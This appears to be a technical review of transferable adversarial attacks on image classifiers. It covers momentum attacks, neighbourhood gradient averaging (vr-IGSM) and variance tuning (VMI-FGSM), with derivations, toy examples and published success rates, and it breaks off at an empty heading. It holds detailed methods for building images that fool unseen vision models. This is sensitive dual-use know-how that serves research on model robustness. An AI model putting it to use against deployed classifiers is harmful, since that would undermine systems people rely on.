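# Gradient-norm penalties and neighbourhood gradient averaging in transferable adversarial attacks

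## How transfer attacks work and how their success is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example using one image classifier and uses it against another. This can work because models with different architectures and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

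Many adversarial examples still fail to transfer, and researchers have proposed many ways to make them transfer more often. Two families of these methods are based on the gradient of the classifier's loss, the set of derivatives that show which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Neighbourhood gradient averaging replaces the gradient at the current image with the mean of gradients at random nearby images. Gradient-norm penalties subtract a term for the size of the gradient from the quantity the attacker maximises, so that the search ends where the loss is flat. Both families modify the same short algorithm, which researchers had developed by 2017.

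### What the attacker knows

The surrogate model is the classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute, and the target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack they are the same model, and the attacker has its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack the attacker doesn't have the target's architecture or weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, sorts black-box attacks by what they need from the target. Score-based attacks use its numerical outputs, decision-based attacks use only its final label, and transfer attacks use nothing from it.

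Attacks that query the target model are slow and conspicuous. They often need hundreds or thousands of queries to produce adversarial examples (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*), and the target's operator can easily detect and block this traffic (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023, *GNP Attack*). A transfer attack creates its adversarial examples without querying the target, so the attacker gets no feedback on whether changes to the image are helping.

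An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as a success, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label. All the figures below are for untargeted attacks.

### The problem and three ways of solving it

Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J(x, y)$ the surrogate's loss. The loss is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label, so it is high when the surrogate thinks the correct label unlikely. The attacker looks for

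$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Under the constraint, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16, or 16/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 299 by 299 pixel image with three colour channels has 268,203 values, and each may move up or down by up to that amount independently of the others.

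The attacker keeps the surrogate classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. The input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Computing it once takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. This is one gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring the computation an attack uses.

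**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses a single gradient evaluation. It treats the loss as linear near $x$, so that a perturbation $\eta$ changes the loss by about $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$. Every pixel then contributes its own change multiplied by its own derivative. The best choice under the constraint is to move each pixel by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where the derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative:

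$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)) .$$

The sign function keeps the sign of each derivative and discards its size. Under the linear approximation, the resulting perturbation is still optimal, because the constraint limits only the largest change to any pixel, not how many pixels change. Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts its output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions cancel on average.

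Real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is a problem for FGSM because it takes one long step in that direction.

**I-FGSM.** The iterative version takes $T$ short steps of length $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)) \,\right], \qquad x_0 = x .$$

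The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. It has no effect with the common step size $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, because $T$ steps of that size change a pixel by at most $\epsilon$, but it matters when the steps are larger.

**MI-FGSM.** Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running sum of past gradients:

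$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\right] .$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old sum carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the attack is I-FGSM, and with a single step it is FGSM. At $\mu = 1$, which Dong and colleagues found to be about the best value for transfer, all past gradients count equally. The attack divides each gradient by the total of its absolute values before adding it to the sum, because the scale of the gradients varies considerably between steps. The sum thus accumulates directions, not raw sizes, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, and this damps updates that would otherwise oscillate.

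Suppose one pixel's normalised derivative alternates between +2 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current derivative, so the pixel's value alternately rises and falls, and after ten steps it is back where it started. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running sum, which goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 4 and never turns negative, so the value rises at every step and ends at the maximum allowed change.

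Momentum made a large practical difference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on the NIPS 2017 contest, records that the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, took first place in both attack tracks. It has since been the usual baseline for transfer attacks.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception-v3, a convolutional network (one that passes small filters over the image), and tried them on three other networks of the same general kind. The percentages of images misclassified were:

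| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM increases the surrogate's loss more than FGSM does, but its images transfer worse. Its success against unseen models fell gradually as Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten. Like I-FGSM, MI-FGSM fools the surrogate on every image, and it roughly doubles the success rate on unseen models. Even so, about half of its images fail to fool Inception-v4, a model closely related to the surrogate.

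Later repetitions of that experiment show how much the results vary. For MI-FGSM from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, with the same budget and number of steps, *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) reports 43.6%, and Ge and colleagues report 51.0%. The studies did not all use the same images, which may account for some of the spread. A five-point difference between figures from two papers therefore means little, and comparisons are safest within one paper's table.

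The standard explanation for poor transfer is overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the pixels corresponding to the weights and the surrogate to the training data. An image tuned hard against a single surrogate fits that surrogate's peculiarities, just as a network trained on too little data memorises it. Different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, and near a given image one network may have small regions of error that the others lack. A greedy search easily gets stuck in these regions, and steadier update directions help it get past them. Dong and colleagues also note that steadier updates make the perturbation larger overall, as with the pixel above, and that a larger perturbation within the same budget may transfer better for that reason alone.

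If overfitting is the problem, remedies for overfitting in training should also help here, and two of them have. Input transformations compute the gradient on altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized and padded ones, much as data augmentation does in training. Model ensembles attack several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model.

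### Sharp and flat maxima

Averaging and gradient penalties draw on a third idea from training, that solutions in flat regions of the loss generalise better than those in sharp regions.

The surrogate's loss forms a landscape over all the images within the budget, and the attacker climbs towards high ground. The target has a different landscape, which the attacker cannot see. If the target's landscape were a copy of the surrogate's, shifted slightly to one side, an adversarial example at the tip of a narrow peak on the surrogate would miss that peak on the target and have a low loss there, while an example in the middle of a broad, high plateau would still have a high loss.

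Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak, where it is $12 - 50d^2$ at distance $d$ from the top, and a broad peak, where it is $10 - 0.5d^2$. An attacker who cares only about the surrogate's loss prefers the narrow peak, because the loss at its top is 12 rather than 10. But if the target's loss surface is shifted by 0.4 relative to the surrogate's, the example at the top of the narrow peak has a loss of only 4 on the target, while the one at the top of the broad peak has a loss of 9.92.

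If the shift is $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x J + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is small when the input gradient is small, which is the argument for penalising the gradient's size. But the gradient is also zero at the top of a sharp peak, where the second term can be large, so a small gradient at one point does not guarantee that the loss is flat around it.

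Ge and colleagues measure flatness by the largest gradient norm within a small radius $\zeta$ of the adversarial example. They explicitly assume that, of two adversarial examples for the same image, the one with the smaller value will tend to transfer better, and they concede that theory linking flatness to transfer is still lacking. Wu and colleagues also motivate their attack by contrasting sharp and flat peaks.

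The idea that adversarial examples transfer better from flat regions of the loss surface remains a hypothesis. Its weak point is the assumption that the target model's loss surface is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. The loss surfaces of two separately trained networks may differ in shape as well as position, so a flat region on one may not exist on the other. A high success rate for an attack designed to find flat regions doesn't confirm the hypothesis either, because the attack could be working for some other reason, so a test has to measure flatness itself.

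### The usual test

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a model misclassifies. Most studies measure it on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or from a set made to match it. They use a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, with $\mu = 1$ for momentum attacks. For years the targets were mostly convolutional networks from the Inception and ResNet families, along with a few versions trained to resist attack. Wang and colleagues now use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and test on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (networks that cut the image into patches and relate them to one another) and five defences. The wider range matters because their MI-FGSM examples fool VGG-16, a convolutional network, 57.9% of the time but the transformer ViT only 14.5%.

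A plain count of misclassifications can inflate the attack's success rate because it includes images that the target already got wrong before the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by choosing images that all seven of their models classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts, for each target detector, only the manipulated images that the detector classified correctly before the attack, so that detectors of different accuracy can be compared fairly. Some work instead reports the target's accuracy after the attack, where lower is better for the attacker.

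The perturbation budget has a large effect on the success rate. Wu and colleagues ran MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 against ten targets at three budgets, using an unusual 5,000 images and 100 steps. The average success rate was about 63% at 16/255, 39% at 8/255 and 17% at 4/255. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the customary 16/255 as a high budget, and success rates measured there are a poor guide to those at 4/255.

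The choice of surrogate can also make transfer attacks seem more or less effective than they are. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common protocol with a single ResNet-50 surrogate can overstate transferability, because choosing a different surrogate is enough to produce high success rates under it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that benchmarks understate the threat by using only undefended surrogates. When the attacker could also pick a defended one, the expected loss of accuracy was 2.15 times as large on ImageNet and 3.73 times as large on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. Both results are reasons to use the same surrogate when comparing two attacks.

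Many published averages include the score on the surrogate itself, which is close to 100% for almost any iterative attack and does not measure transfer. The black-box average excludes it. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM has a printed average of 38.3% over thirteen models, but its average over the twelve that are not the surrogate is 33.1%. Including the surrogate can also hide differences between attacks. FGSM leads I-FGSM by only 2.6 points in the printed averages (30.3% to 27.7%), but by 7.0 points without the surrogate, because I-FGSM's 99.6% on ResNet-50 raised its printed average. The distortion is worst when an ensemble attack uses several surrogates. Ge and colleagues print an average of 66.06% for MI-FGSM over eight models, three of which were surrogates; the average over the other five is 46.3%.

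## Averaging the gradient over random neighbours

A gradient describes the loss surface at one exact point. If the surface is rough on a small scale, the gradient a short distance away can point in a quite different direction. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, proposed computing the gradient at many noisy copies of the image and following the average. (They are not the team behind the GNP attack, whose first author is also called Wu.)

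Two earlier findings prompted the idea. Research on "shattered gradients" had found that deep networks have very noisy gradients even when they are well trained. Work on interpretability had found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image shows more clearly which pixels matter to the classifier. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noise in the gradients also makes adversarial examples transfer less well.

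### The smoothed loss

Instead of the surrogate's loss $J$, the attacker maximises its average under random noise:

$$J_\sigma(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\, J(x' + \xi, y) \,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $\xi$ is an image of Gaussian noise, with an independent value of standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel. The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on $x'$, so the derivative can move inside the average:

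$$\nabla J_\sigma(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\, \nabla J(x' + \xi, y) \,\right] .$$

The gradient of the smoothed loss is therefore the average of the ordinary gradients at noisy copies of the image. We can't compute this average exactly for a deep network, but we can estimate it with the mean gradient over $m$ random copies. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and its variance is proportional to $1/m$. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) sets out the general theory. Its convergence guarantees require a convex function, which a neural network's loss is not, but the unbiasedness and the $1/m$ scaling of the variance hold without convexity.

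Smoothing also changes which maxima the attacker prefers. Consider the narrow peak ($12 - 50d^2$) and the broad one ($10 - 0.5d^2$) from the previous section. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.4$, $d^2$ averages 0.16 at the top of each peak, so the smoothed loss there is 4 for the narrow peak and 9.92 for the broad one. An attacker who maximises the smoothed loss therefore chooses the broad peak. A shift of 0.4 between surrogate and target gives the same two values. Wu and colleagues explain the connection in terms of robustness, arguing that an adversarial example that survives random noise should also survive the differences between two models.

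### The vr-IGSM attack

The variance-reduced iterative gradient sign method, or vr-IGSM, is I-FGSM with the averaged gradient in place of the ordinary one. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ independent noise images $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_m$ with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Add each one to the current adversarial example $x_t$ and compute the surrogate's input gradient there.
3. Average the $m$ gradients.
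4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its average, then bring any pixel outside the perturbation budget or the range 0 to 255 back to the limit.

In symbols,

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla J(x_t + \xi_i, y), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(G_t) \,\right] .$$

The noise determines only where the attacker measures the gradient and is not added to the adversarial example. The attack needs $mT$ gradient evaluations for $T$ iterations, compared with $T$ for I-FGSM. The version with a single step of size $\epsilon$ is called vr-FGSM. The later conference version of the work, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020), renames the attack sg-IGSM, for "smoothed gradient".

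Wu and colleagues usually set $\sigma = 15$ with a budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. About a third of the noise values exceed the budget, and the noise's Euclidean length is about that of the largest allowed perturbation. Most of the sampled neighbours therefore lie well outside the region where the finished example must stay.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

A loss with a single input shows the effect. Let

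$$J(x) = x + 0.2\sin(50x), \qquad J'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(50x) .$$

The loss rises steadily with $x$, apart from a ripple only 0.2 high. But the ripple is so rapid that it dominates the gradient, which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47% of points. An attacker who follows the sign of the raw gradient therefore picks the right direction only slightly more often than chance.

Averaging the gradient over all points within $\zeta$ on either side gives

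$$1 + 10\cos(50x) \cdot \frac{\sin(50\zeta)}{50\zeta} .$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$ the interval holds almost exactly eight ripples, whose positive and negative slopes cancel. The average stays between about 0.95 and 1.05, very close to the slope of the trend. A slightly different radius that cuts a ripple in half would let the average vary by up to about 0.4 either way, still too little to reverse the sign. Gaussian noise gives a cleaner result because it has no sharp edge. It multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so rapid waves nearly vanish and slow ones remain.

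Averaging also reduces the curvature. The second derivative of this loss reaches 500 in magnitude, but stays below 3 after averaging over ±0.5. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) derives the general form of this result for the attack by Wu and colleagues, showing that Gaussian noise smooths the Hessian as well as the gradient.

Too large a radius can make the averaged gradient wrong, because real trends don't continue forever. Suppose the trend is $\sin x$ instead of $x$, so that its slope near $x = 0$ is close to 1. Averaging over ±ζ multiplies that slope by $\sin(\zeta)/\zeta$, which is 0.96 at a radius of 0.5 but only 0.05 at a radius of 3. At a radius of 4 it is −0.19, and the averaged gradient points the wrong way. Taking more samples doesn't reduce this error, because the exact average is itself biased. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic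 Optimization* gives bounds that show the same trade-off. As the radius grows, the bound on how fast the smoothed gradient can change falls in inverse proportion, while the bound on the gap between the smoothed function and the original grows in direct proportion. The algorithm in that paper shrinks the radius as it runs, whereas vr-IGSM keeps $\sigma$ fixed.

For averaging to improve transfer, the surrogate and target must share the slow variation in the gradient, and the rapid variation must be peculiar to the surrogate. Averaging doesn't guarantee either condition, because it removes rapid variation whether or not the target shares it and keeps slow variation even if only the surrogate has it. Wu and colleagues argue that two accurate models must have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, because both approximate the true boundaries between classes, and that they differ in their local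 fluctuations. This argument is plausible but needs evidence.

### Sampling noise

The average gradient can be computed exactly for a sine wave, but for an image classifier the attacker has to estimate it from $m$ samples. In the example, the gradient at a single random neighbour has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the mean of $m$ gradients has a standard deviation of about $7.1/\sqrt{m}$. The trend being estimated has a slope of 1.

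| Samples | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 47% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 2% |

With 20 samples, the number Wu and colleagues usually used in their experiments, the sign is still wrong about a quarter of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Even an average this noisy is useful. If every pixel of an image behaved like the example, and the target's loss followed only the trend, one FGSM step along the raw gradient would move 53% of the pixels the right way and 47% the wrong way. The target's loss would then rise by only about 6% of the largest possible increase. Averaging 20 samples per step would raise this share to 47%, and averaging 100 would raise it to 84%.

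Momentum reduces the noise further without extra gradient evaluations, because the running sum reuses the samples from earlier steps. If $\mu = 1$ and the trend stays the same, the sum is as reliable as an average of 100 samples after five steps of 20 samples each, and of 200 after ten. In the example, momentum increases how far a pixel gets towards its limit in ten steps from 47% to 81% on average. Without momentum, the pixel moves the wrong way on about a quarter of its steps, and each wrong step cancels a right one. Real gradients change direction as the image moves, so old samples are less useful than this calculation assumes.

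### Do smoothed gradients match the target better?

Wu and colleagues tested this directly on ImageNet by measuring the cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used two pairs of models, one from the same family (VGG-13 and VGG-16) and one from different families (DenseNet-121 and a VGG network). They smoothed the surrogate's gradient with $\sigma = 15$, left the target's gradient unsmoothed, and averaged the similarity over 5,000 images. In both pairs, the smoothed gradient was closer to the target's than the raw gradient, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of samples used for smoothing.

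The similarities remained small, at roughly 0.2 or less, but still far above chance, since two random directions in 100,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. They may stay low partly because the target's own gradient is noisy. If each model's gradient consisted of a shared part of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 3, the two raw gradients would have a cosine of 0.10, and removing the noise from the surrogate's gradient would raise it only to 0.32.

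In a second test, Wu and Zhu split the gradient of ResNet-34 into two perpendicular parts, the smoothed gradient (from 1,000 samples) and the remainder. They then moved a photograph of a table lamp along each direction. On ResNet-34, a small movement along either direction changed the label. On DenseNet-121, a small movement along the smoothed gradient changed the label, but even a large movement along the remainder did not. A single photograph is weak evidence, but they report consistent results with other pairs of models.

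He, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, thought an earlier version of the work did not support the proposed split into a transferable part and a noisy part, and they tested the split another way. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. They attacked nine copies jointly to find the shared part of a perturbation, then removed the component along that shared direction from the perturbation made on the tenth copy.

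The full perturbation fooled the tenth copy on 68.3% of images and five held-out copies on 46.7%. The private part alone fooled the tenth copy on 60.2% of images but the held-out copies on only 20.3%. The shared part did almost equally well on both, at 63.7% and 59.5%. In the original perturbation, the private part was about 3.4 times as long as the shared part. When He and colleagues recombined the two with twice as much weight on the shared part, success on unseen copies rose from 51.0% to 65.2%, and success on the tenth copy fell by only 1.3 points.

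This is good evidence that much of an ordinary perturbation exploits one particular trained network. However, the experiments used small images and networks trained for only ten epochs, and He and colleagues removed the network-specific part by averaging over retrained networks, not noisy inputs. Only the tests by Wu and colleagues bear on whether input noise isolates the same part.

### Success rates on ImageNet

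For their main comparison, Wu and colleagues used five convolutional networks from three families, each in turn as the surrogate and as the target. The budget was 15, and for each experiment they chose 5,000 images that all the models classified correctly. They gave I-FGSM 100 steps and vr-IGSM five steps with 20 samples each, so both attacks used 100 gradient evaluations per image. They also tested the single-step versions. These are the percentages for some of the pairs, with the mean over all 20:

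| Surrogate → target | FGSM | I-FGSM | vr-FGSM | vr-IGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 34.4 | 50.1 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-152 → DenseNet-121 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 67.2 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-34 → VGG-19 | 46.7 | 49.1 | 68.8 | 74.5 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 46.4 | 41.6 |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 54.2 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 96.4 |
| Mean of all 20 pairs | 39.5 | 47.4 | 65.0 | 71.6 |
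| Gradient evaluations | 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

With equal computation, averaging raised the mean success rate by 24 points. I-FGSM's 100 steps do not appear to have put it at a disadvantage, although extra steps can make an example overfit the surrogate. In a separate experiment with only five steps, I-FGSM examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, compared with 62.2% after 100 steps. From VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, the rate was 15.9% after five steps and 24.1% after 100.

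Most of the gain comes from averaging alone, without repeated steps. With a single step and 20 gradient evaluations, vr-FGSM beats 100-step I-FGSM by almost 18 points on average. vr-IGSM takes five times as much computation as vr-FGSM and adds less than seven points. When attacks transfer from the VGG surrogates to the other two families, the extra steps add essentially nothing.

Averaging also combined well with other methods. When Wu and colleagues attacked ensembles of two or three surrogates, averaging raised the mean success rate over 12 ensemble and target pairs from 43% to 74%. The attacks with and without averaging both used 200 gradient evaluations per surrogate. Success was measured more strictly in this experiment, since the correct label had to drop out of the target's five most likely answers.

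Results averaged over six pairs of models were 58% for MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, 70% for vr-IGSM, and 81% for the two combined. Comparing the first two is unfair to MI-FGSM, because it used five gradient evaluations and vr-IGSM used 100. Comparing vr-IGSM with and without momentum is fair, because adding momentum requires no further gradients, and it raised the average by 11 points. This gain is consistent with 20 samples leaving a good deal of noise for momentum to average out, although momentum also helps without sampling.

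The method did little when the surrogate was a poor classifier. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10, averaging raised the success rate of attacks on a DenseNet from 85.9% to 97.6% when the surrogate was ResNet-20. When the surrogate was LeNet, a small, old network with a test accuracy of only 76.9%, the rate rose from 30.6% to 31.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute LeNet's weakness as a surrogate to decision boundaries unlike those of accurate models. If they are right, smoothing LeNet's loss recovers a trend that the target doesn't share. A similar mismatch may explain why attacks from VGG-19 on ResNet-152 had low success rates even after smoothing.

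Wu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on DenseNet-121, rotated, blurred or compressed them, or added noise, and counted how often ResNet-34 went back to classifying them correctly. This happened less often with examples made from averaged gradients, even though the averaging had used only Gaussian noise.

All these targets were undefended convolutional networks from 2018 or earlier. Wang and colleagues list using several neighbours' gradients among the general lessons of their 2026 benchmark, but they did not test vr-IGSM. Their support for plain averaging is therefore indirect, since it comes from later attacks that add other changes. One of these is Wang and He's variance tuning, which uses neighbours' gradients to correct the current gradient.

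### Choosing the radius and the number of samples

Wu and colleagues varied both settings for the single-step attack, with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 as surrogates. Success rose as $\sigma$ increased from zero, peaked when $\sigma$ was about 15 for ResNet-18 and about 20 for DenseNet-161, and then fell. They attribute the fall to bias and the poor results at small $\sigma$ to insufficient smoothing, in line with the sine example. Because the best value depends on the surrogate, an attacker who copies it from another paper may lose some of the benefit.

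Wu and Zhu found that more samples always helped, but the benefit began to level off at about 30, and they used 20 in their other experiments. An attacker with a fixed number of gradient evaluations must divide them between samples and steps, and these experiments don't show how best to do that for attacks with many steps. Ge and colleagues later tested the radius and number of samples for another attack that uses sampled neighbours.

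### Averaging gradients and averaging perturbations

vr-IGSM averages the gradients first and takes the sign afterwards. An attacker could instead run the attack several times and average the finished perturbations, but the result would be different, because the sign function discards the size of each gradient.

In the sine example, the exact average of the gradients is about 1, so its sign is positive and one FGSM step raises the input by the full $\epsilon$. If the attacker takes the sign at each neighbour before averaging, 53% of the steps go up and 47% go down, so the average step is a rise of only about $0.06\epsilon$. The two methods can also move a pixel in opposite directions. If four neighbours have a gradient of +1 and a fifth has −9, the mean gradient is −1 and the pixel goes down, but four of the five separate steps go up, so their average moves it up.

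Averaging finished adversarial examples keeps the result within the budget, because the mean of several values within $\epsilon$ of the original is also within $\epsilon$. However, it makes the perturbation smaller wherever the runs disagree. The runs may also end at different maxima of the loss, and an image halfway between two maxima may have a lower loss than either.

*Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages finished adversarial examples from repeated random runs, or from runs with different settings, and explicitly assumes that they all lie in the same basin of error. If a researcher has already made these runs while tuning the attack, the method needs no additional ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) averages along the path of a fine-tuning stage in a targeted attack to try to reach a flatter region. He and colleagues also use averages of finished perturbations to justify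 their decomposition. They argue that if each trained copy adds its own private component with a mean of zero, averaging over many copies leaves the shared component. In their experiments, however, they attacked the copies jointly.

*Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) is closer to vr-IGSM because it aggregates directions during the attack. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) interprets vr-IGSM as roughly a combination of the perturbations from many separate attacks, which makes the distinction somewhat less clear. This interpretation relies on strong simplifying assumptions about the network, which make noise on its input equivalent to noise on its output. With real sign-gradient steps, it still matters whether averaging happens before or after taking the sign.

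## Using neighbour gradients as a correction

vr-IGSM discards the gradient at the current image and follows the average over its neighbours. Several later attacks keep the current gradient and use gradients from other points to correct it. They differ in where those points lie and how much weight they get, though some of them are closer to plain averaging than their formulas suggest.

### Variance tuning

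Wang and He base their attack on a quantity they call the gradient variance:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla J(x, y), \qquad r_i \sim U[-\zeta, \zeta]^d .$$

Each $r_i$ is a noise image whose $d$ pixel values are drawn independently and uniformly from $[-\zeta, \zeta]$. The neighbourhood radius $\zeta = \beta\epsilon$ is a multiple of the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

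$V$ is the neighbours' mean gradient minus the gradient at the centre, $x$. Despite its name, it is not a statistical variance, which is an average squared distance from the mean and so can't be negative. Each pixel has its own value of $V$, which can be positive or negative. $V$ can also be zero even when the neighbours' gradients vary. If the loss is quadratic, for example, the gradient changes steadily from one side of $x$ to the other, so the differences on opposite sides cancel and $V$ is zero when the average is exact.

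For a small radius, a Taylor expansion shows what $V$ does measure:

$$V(x) \approx \frac{\zeta^2}{6}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x) ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, one for each pixel value. At a sharp peak this sum is strongly negative. Adding $V$ to the gradient therefore pushes the image towards places where the loss curves downwards less, which is the same preference for broad peaks that smoothing creates.

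VMI-FGSM adds this correction to MI-FGSM. The attack starts from the original image with the running sum $g_0$ and the correction $v_0$ both at zero, and each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, $\nabla J(x_t, y)$.
2. Add the correction $v_t$ left over from the previous step, normalise, and add the result to the running sum:
$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t, y) + v_t}{\|\nabla J(x_t, y) + v_t\|_1} .$$
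3. Sample $N$ neighbours of $x_t$ and compute $v_{t+1} = V(x_t)$ for use in the next step.
4. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $g_{t+1}$.

Each step takes $N + 1$ gradient evaluations, so ten steps with the usual 20 neighbours take 210, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. The 20 neighbour gradients from the last step don't affect the finished image, so skipping them reduces the total to 190.

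VNI-FGSM applies the same correction to NI-FGSM, a version of the momentum attack that computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, $x_t + \alpha\mu g_t$. This look-ahead comes from Nesterov's work on optimisation and requires no extra gradient evaluations.

### What the one-step delay changes

Suppose the attacker used the correction from the current step instead of the previous one. The gradient at $x_t$ would then cancel:

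$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J(x_t + r_i) .$$

Only the plain neighbour average remains, so the attack would be vr-IGSM with momentum and uniform noise. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues write the VMI-FGSM update without the delay, so their version, as written, is plain averaging.

With the delay, the cancellation is incomplete. Writing $\bar G(x)$ for the neighbour average at $x$, the attack follows

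$$\nabla J(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \bar G(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla J(x_t) - \nabla J(x_{t-1})\right] .$$

This is the previous step's average plus the change in the raw gradient since then. The update in SVRG, one of the variance-reduction methods for training that inspired Wang and He, has the same form. It adds the change in a noisy gradient to an average computed at an earlier point. Both methods work best when the noise is nearly the same at the two points, so it cancels.

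In the sine example from the previous section, the combined gradient is about $1 + 10\cos(50x_t) - 10\cos(50x_{t-1})$. If the step is much shorter than the ripple's wavelength, the two cosine terms cancel, leaving the trend. If the step is half a wavelength, the terms reinforce each other and the ripple doubles. The correction reduces the ripple only when the step is shorter than a sixth of a wavelength.

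Momentum repairs most of this. With $\mu = 1$, the raw gradient that the attack subtracts at one step is the one it added at the step before. If the normalisation divides by about the same amount each time, the running sum is therefore proportional to

$$\bar G(x_0) + \bar G(x_1) + \dots + \bar G(x_{t-1}) + \nabla J(x_t) .$$

Every term in the sum is a neighbour average except the newest, which is a raw gradient. By the tenth step of the sine example, the nine averages add up to about 9 and the raw gradient lies between −9 and 11, so the total is almost never negative. MI-FGSM adds up ten raw gradients, and if their ripples are unrelated, the total is negative about a third of the time.

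VMI-FGSM is close to momentum with neighbour averaging, except that the latest gradient is unsmoothed. It is unclear whether this difference helps, because Wang and He's ablations vary the radius and the number of samples but not the delay in applying the correction.

### Results and settings for variance tuning

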